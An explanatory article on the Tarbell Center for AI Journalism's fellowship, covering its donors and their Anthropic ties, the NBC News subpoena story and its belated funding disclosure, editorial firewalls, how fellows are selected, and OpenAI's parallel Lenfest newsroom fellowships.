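Even when a fellow gets a good scoop, the fellowship may not have increased the amount of AI reporting, because the host might have paid for a reporter itself. A small newsletter probably could not have afforded one, but Bloomberg or CNBC could, and the more important AI becomes as a story, the more likely a large newsroom would have filled the position without help. In that case, much of the stipend is a subsidy to the host. The Center could reduce this risk by choosing newsrooms without an AI reporter, or by asking larger hosts to pay part of the salary.

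## Who pays for the fellowship, and does that affect the reporting?

Nearly all of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's known income comes from donors who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Trace's entry for the center lists 17 grants between 2022 and 2026, worth $25,993,457 in total.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
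| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman | $10,543 | Under 0.1% |
| Six donors on Manifund, since refunded | $28,650 | 0.1% |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn is a programmer who helped build Skype. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports projects that help effective altruism grow. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI.

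In September 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refunded everything it had raised on Manifund because it objected to Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison. Ellison had pleaded guilty to her part in the FTX fraud, having run Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of it. Without the refunded money, Trace's total is about $25.96 million from five funders.

Some of these figures match the funders' own records. The Future of Life Institute lists the same $150,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises Tallinn's grant rounds, recommended $783,000 in general support for the Center in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, with $200,000 of that depending on matching gifts from other donors. For Coefficient, Good Ventures' *Training for Good* records a $999,000 grant in September 2023 to Training for Good, which then ran the fellowship. The grant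 paid for the fellowship, an extension for one fellow and the organisation's general running costs. If this is one of the five Coefficient grants on Trace, the other four average about $5.5 million, so Coefficient's support has grown substantially.

The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology projects, lists seven donors to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism that are missing from Trace's list, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. It doesn't give amounts.

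These donors support the whole Center, including its reporting grants, residencies and *Transformer*, so none of the totals is the fellowship's budget. Stipends for the 2026 cohort probably come to less than $2 million.

### Why these donors pay for journalism

Good Ventures filed its 2023 grant under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". That category is unusual for a journalism programme and suggests that the funder valued the fellowship mainly for its effect on AI risk. Earlier that year, Moskovitz had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

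The Center appealed to the same concern. In the Center's call for the 2024 cohort, Cillian_ wrote that expert journalists could "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI". In its September 2025 appeal to donors, the Center said it wanted every major newsroom to have a team of reporters who deeply understand those risks, and AI to be covered at least as urgently as climate change.

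Donors with these beliefs do not need to control any story to get what they want. If they are right about the danger, accurate reporting by people who understand AI will probably bring it to the attention of voters and officials. This is the best reason to think the donors' motives are compatible with honest journalism, but it assumes that well-informed reporters will mostly agree with the donors about what matters.

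Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's director of communications, described its position more mildly to Tani, saying AI could speed up science and economic growth but also pose "unprecedented risks". Bajekal is a former executive editor of *TIME*, one of the fellowship's hosts.

Two of the donors have also invested in the AI company Anthropic. When it announced its first large funding round in May 2021, Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the Center, calls Moskovitz a "major shareholder" in Anthropic but gives no source or figure for his current holding.

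Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so a damaging story about OpenAI could benefit an Anthropic investor. Stories that make people afraid of AI in general are harder to explain this way, because they could also hurt Anthropic. The Dossier argues that Anthropic wants strict regulation to keep competitors out, which would give its investors a reason to welcome such stories. Whether regulation would keep competitors out depends on the law. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would burden Anthropic and spare most of its smaller rivals.

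### The NBC News story

The best-known dispute over the fellowship began with OpenAI's legal battle against its co-founder Elon Musk. During the case, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it. One subpoena went to Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project. According to Futurism, he said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to.

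Another subpoena went to Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees that had helped draft SB 53, California's law on transparency in advanced AI. On 10 October 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of intimidation in a widely read thread on X, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Calvin believed OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to frighten its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he said the subpoenas were part of preserving evidence for the lawsuit.

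That October, NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow who had joined NBC the month before, and the Future of Life Institute was one of the organisations in the story.

OpenAI then complained privately to NBC. Tani reported in December that the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. It pointed out that the Center paid the author and the Future of Life Institute helped fund the Center. NBC "quietly appended" a disclosure to the article. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, NBC told readers in the disclosure that the Center pays the fellow's salary and receives some of its funding from the institute.

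OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Cillian Crosson, the Center's executive director, said it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing the findings. The *Examiner* published its article around the time Semafor began asking about the fellowship. Tani noted the timing but reported no evidence that OpenAI was behind the article.

The institute's money is unlikely to have influenced the story. Its $150,000 grant is a tiny part of the Center's income, and the institute announced it in February 2025, seven months before the fellow started at NBC. The grant was also for a different programme. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes it as support for reporting grants to established journalists who investigate "current & future harms from AI". The grant may have freed some of the Center's other money for the fellowship, but at most a small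 amount.

NBC should still have told its readers from the start. The story was about a conflict between OpenAI and several nonprofits, one of which was a donor to the organisation that paid the reporter. Readers could reasonably have decided that this did not matter, but they needed to know about it first.

### Undisclosed conflicts

The usual rule in nonprofit journalism is to disclose a funding relationship whenever a story mentions a funder. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, promised to do so in its *Gift Acceptance Policy*. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* has the same rule, and also requires a disclosure when a reporter interviews someone who works for a funder. Transformer last updated the policy on 8 September 2025, a few weeks before NBC ran its story without a disclosure.

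*Transformer*'s policy does not apply to fellows, who follow the rules of their host newsrooms. The host therefore has to disclose a conflict, although the Center knows much more about its own donors. NBC's editors may not have known about the grant. The Center could have prevented the problem by giving them a list of its funders and asking them to check it before publishing the fellow's stories.

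Such a list would not catch every connection, because the Center's donors also fund many of the organisations that AI reporters write about. The 2025 grant round that included a recommended $783,000 for the Center also included $516,000 for Encode. The *Examiner*'s account of NBC's disclosure mentions only the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. Other recipients in that round included METR, which tests AI models, and the Center for AI Safety, both obvious sources of expert comment for a reporter.

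Some people who have assessed the Center have ties to its funding. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed it in November 2025, was one of the twelve evaluators in Tallinn's round earlier that year. Marius Hobbhahn, who praised fellows' accuracy, directed money to the Center through Manifund, so until the refund, a fellow who quoted him was quoting a donor to the Center. A leading expert on the ethics of nonprofit media declined to comment on the fellowship when Tani asked, because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

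Disclosing every indirect tie would be impractical. A standard line on all fellows' stories, naming the Center and linking to a list of its donors, would usually be enough, and editors could add a specific note when a story involves a donor. The Dossier complains that most readers scroll past the similar line on articles supported by the Center's reporting grants. That may be true, but the line lets sceptical readers find out who paid.

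### What the firewall can prevent

Editorial firewalls are meant to stop the possible influence that disclosures tell readers about. The Center has two: its funders have no say in what it supports editorially, and it has no say in what fellows report. Crosson told Tani that the Center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Bajekal said that Coefficient is not involved in coverage decisions either.

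This matches what Tani heard about host newsrooms, where the outlets' own editors direct the fellows. The *Examiner*, although critical of the fellowship, acknowledged that fellows' stories get the same fact-checking as everyone else's. A donor who wanted to kill a story would therefore have to persuade an editor who works for neither the donor nor the Center. This protects well against direct interference, and neither Tani nor the *Examiner* reported that a funder or the Center had tried to change a fellow's story.

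Editorial independence is weaker protection against self-censorship. Fellows know who pays them, and some will hope for a second year at their newsroom, which the Center has funded in the past, or for one of its reporting grants later. A fellow with a damaging tip about Coefficient Giving might leave it to someone else even if nobody pressures them to. An independent editor can help only if they hear about the tip.

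A firewall also does not affect decisions the Center makes before a fellow enters the newsroom, including whom to choose and which subject to fund.

### Who gets to be a fellow

The Dossier argues that an organisation does not need to edit a reporter's copy when it can "choose which reporters are funded". This argument was mainly about the Center's reporting grants, where staff make the final decision if the judges disagree. But it is stronger for the fellowship, because a grant supports one project while a fellow may write dozens of stories.

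The *Examiner* tried to show the effect of this choice by reviewing articles by the 2025 cohort. AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Fellows also wrote about chatbots that might encourage self-harm, AI models that mislead users, deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use. The *Examiner* concluded that many of these angles were popular with AI safety advocates.

This is weak evidence of bias. The *Examiner* did not give numbers or compare the fellows with other AI reporters, many of whom cover the same subjects. Cheating and data centres' energy use are not particular concerns of effective altruists. The *Examiner* also pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives any newsroom a reason to publish them, whoever pays the reporter.

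The Center states on its website, as the *Examiner* noted, that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". This answers the objection more directly than the firewall does, but a lot depends on what the Center means by "understanding". The Center blames scepticism about transformative AI largely on a lack of study, so its staff might mistake a well-read sceptic for a poorly informed one. The wording of its calls for applicants has at least become more neutral since 2025.

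Host newsrooms are a more reliable check, because their editors interview candidates and can turn down anyone who seems to have an agenda. But the Center screens candidates first, so the editors can't interview a good sceptic it has rejected.

Fellows have published scoops critical of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is good evidence against the theory that the fellowship exists to help Anthropic's investors. These scoops are less useful for judging whether the Center prefers people who worry about AI, since such people often criticise Anthropic too.

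Favourable stories about AI are more relevant to whether funding affects the reporting. The *Examiner* cited the fellow at the *South China Morning Post*, who reported that a Chinese technology company had used AI to make its research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study on the harm that flattering chatbots might do to mental health. One would expect an ordinary technology reporter to cover both kinds of story. An investigation of an AI safety group, or of one of the Center's own donors, would be even stronger evidence of independence.

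### Which beats get a reporter

NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. The *Examiner* used this to argue that the donors' money gives their favoured subject an advantage when newsrooms are shrinking. The fellow did not necessarily take anyone's job, because NBC could not have used the Center's money to keep, say, a health reporter, but NBC did have a subsidised AI reporter while it was cutting other staff.

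The fellowship is designed to increase coverage of AI, and it can do so even when the host's editors control every story a fellow writes. Tani thought the offer of talented young reporters had been "hard to resist" for media companies short of money. But with public trust in the media at a record low, he advised editors to think twice before taking journalists paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view.

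Many nonprofit newsrooms accept money to cover particular subjects. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy* follows the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, which allow such donations but require a firewall between news decisions and all sources of revenue. Report for America, which like Tarbell places reporters in other organisations' newsrooms, leaves all editorial and publishing decisions to the host under its *Fundraising Guidelines* and gives donors no influence over them.

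The Tarbell Fellowship follows much the same model, but the Center is unusually dependent on one funder with strong views about the subject. If Coefficient lost interest, the Center would have to replace nearly nine-tenths of its known income. More donors would make it more independent, which is partly why the Survival and Flourishing Fund offers matching pledges. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the Manifund donors, thought instead that organisations should not try "very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from outside Open Philanthropy, because competition for other donations was bad for effective altruism. This is poor advice for a charity that pays journalists and needs to be independent of its funders, though it may be sensible for a research charity.

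The Center's influence over what newsrooms cover is also growing. Under the $10 million institutional grants programme that Roush reported in October 2026, recipients make their own editorial decisions, but the Center sets priority subjects such as AI companies, lobbying and jobs.

OpenAI also pays for fellowships in newsrooms. In October 2024, it and Microsoft backed a $10 million programme run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism (Deck, 2024, *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies*). The programme has placed AI engineers in 11 American news organisations for two years each. OpenAI has since added another $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for its products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

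Lenfest fellows build tools and do not report on AI. One at the *Philadelphia Inquirer* made a chatbot that searches the newspaper's archive. OpenAI is therefore not paying for stories about itself or its rivals, but the newsrooms may come to rely on its credits. The *Inquirer*'s technology chief said he would much rather experiment with the credits than "on my own dime". Readers of the paper's reporting on OpenAI have as good a reason to know about those credits as NBC's readers had to know about the Future of Life Institute's grant.
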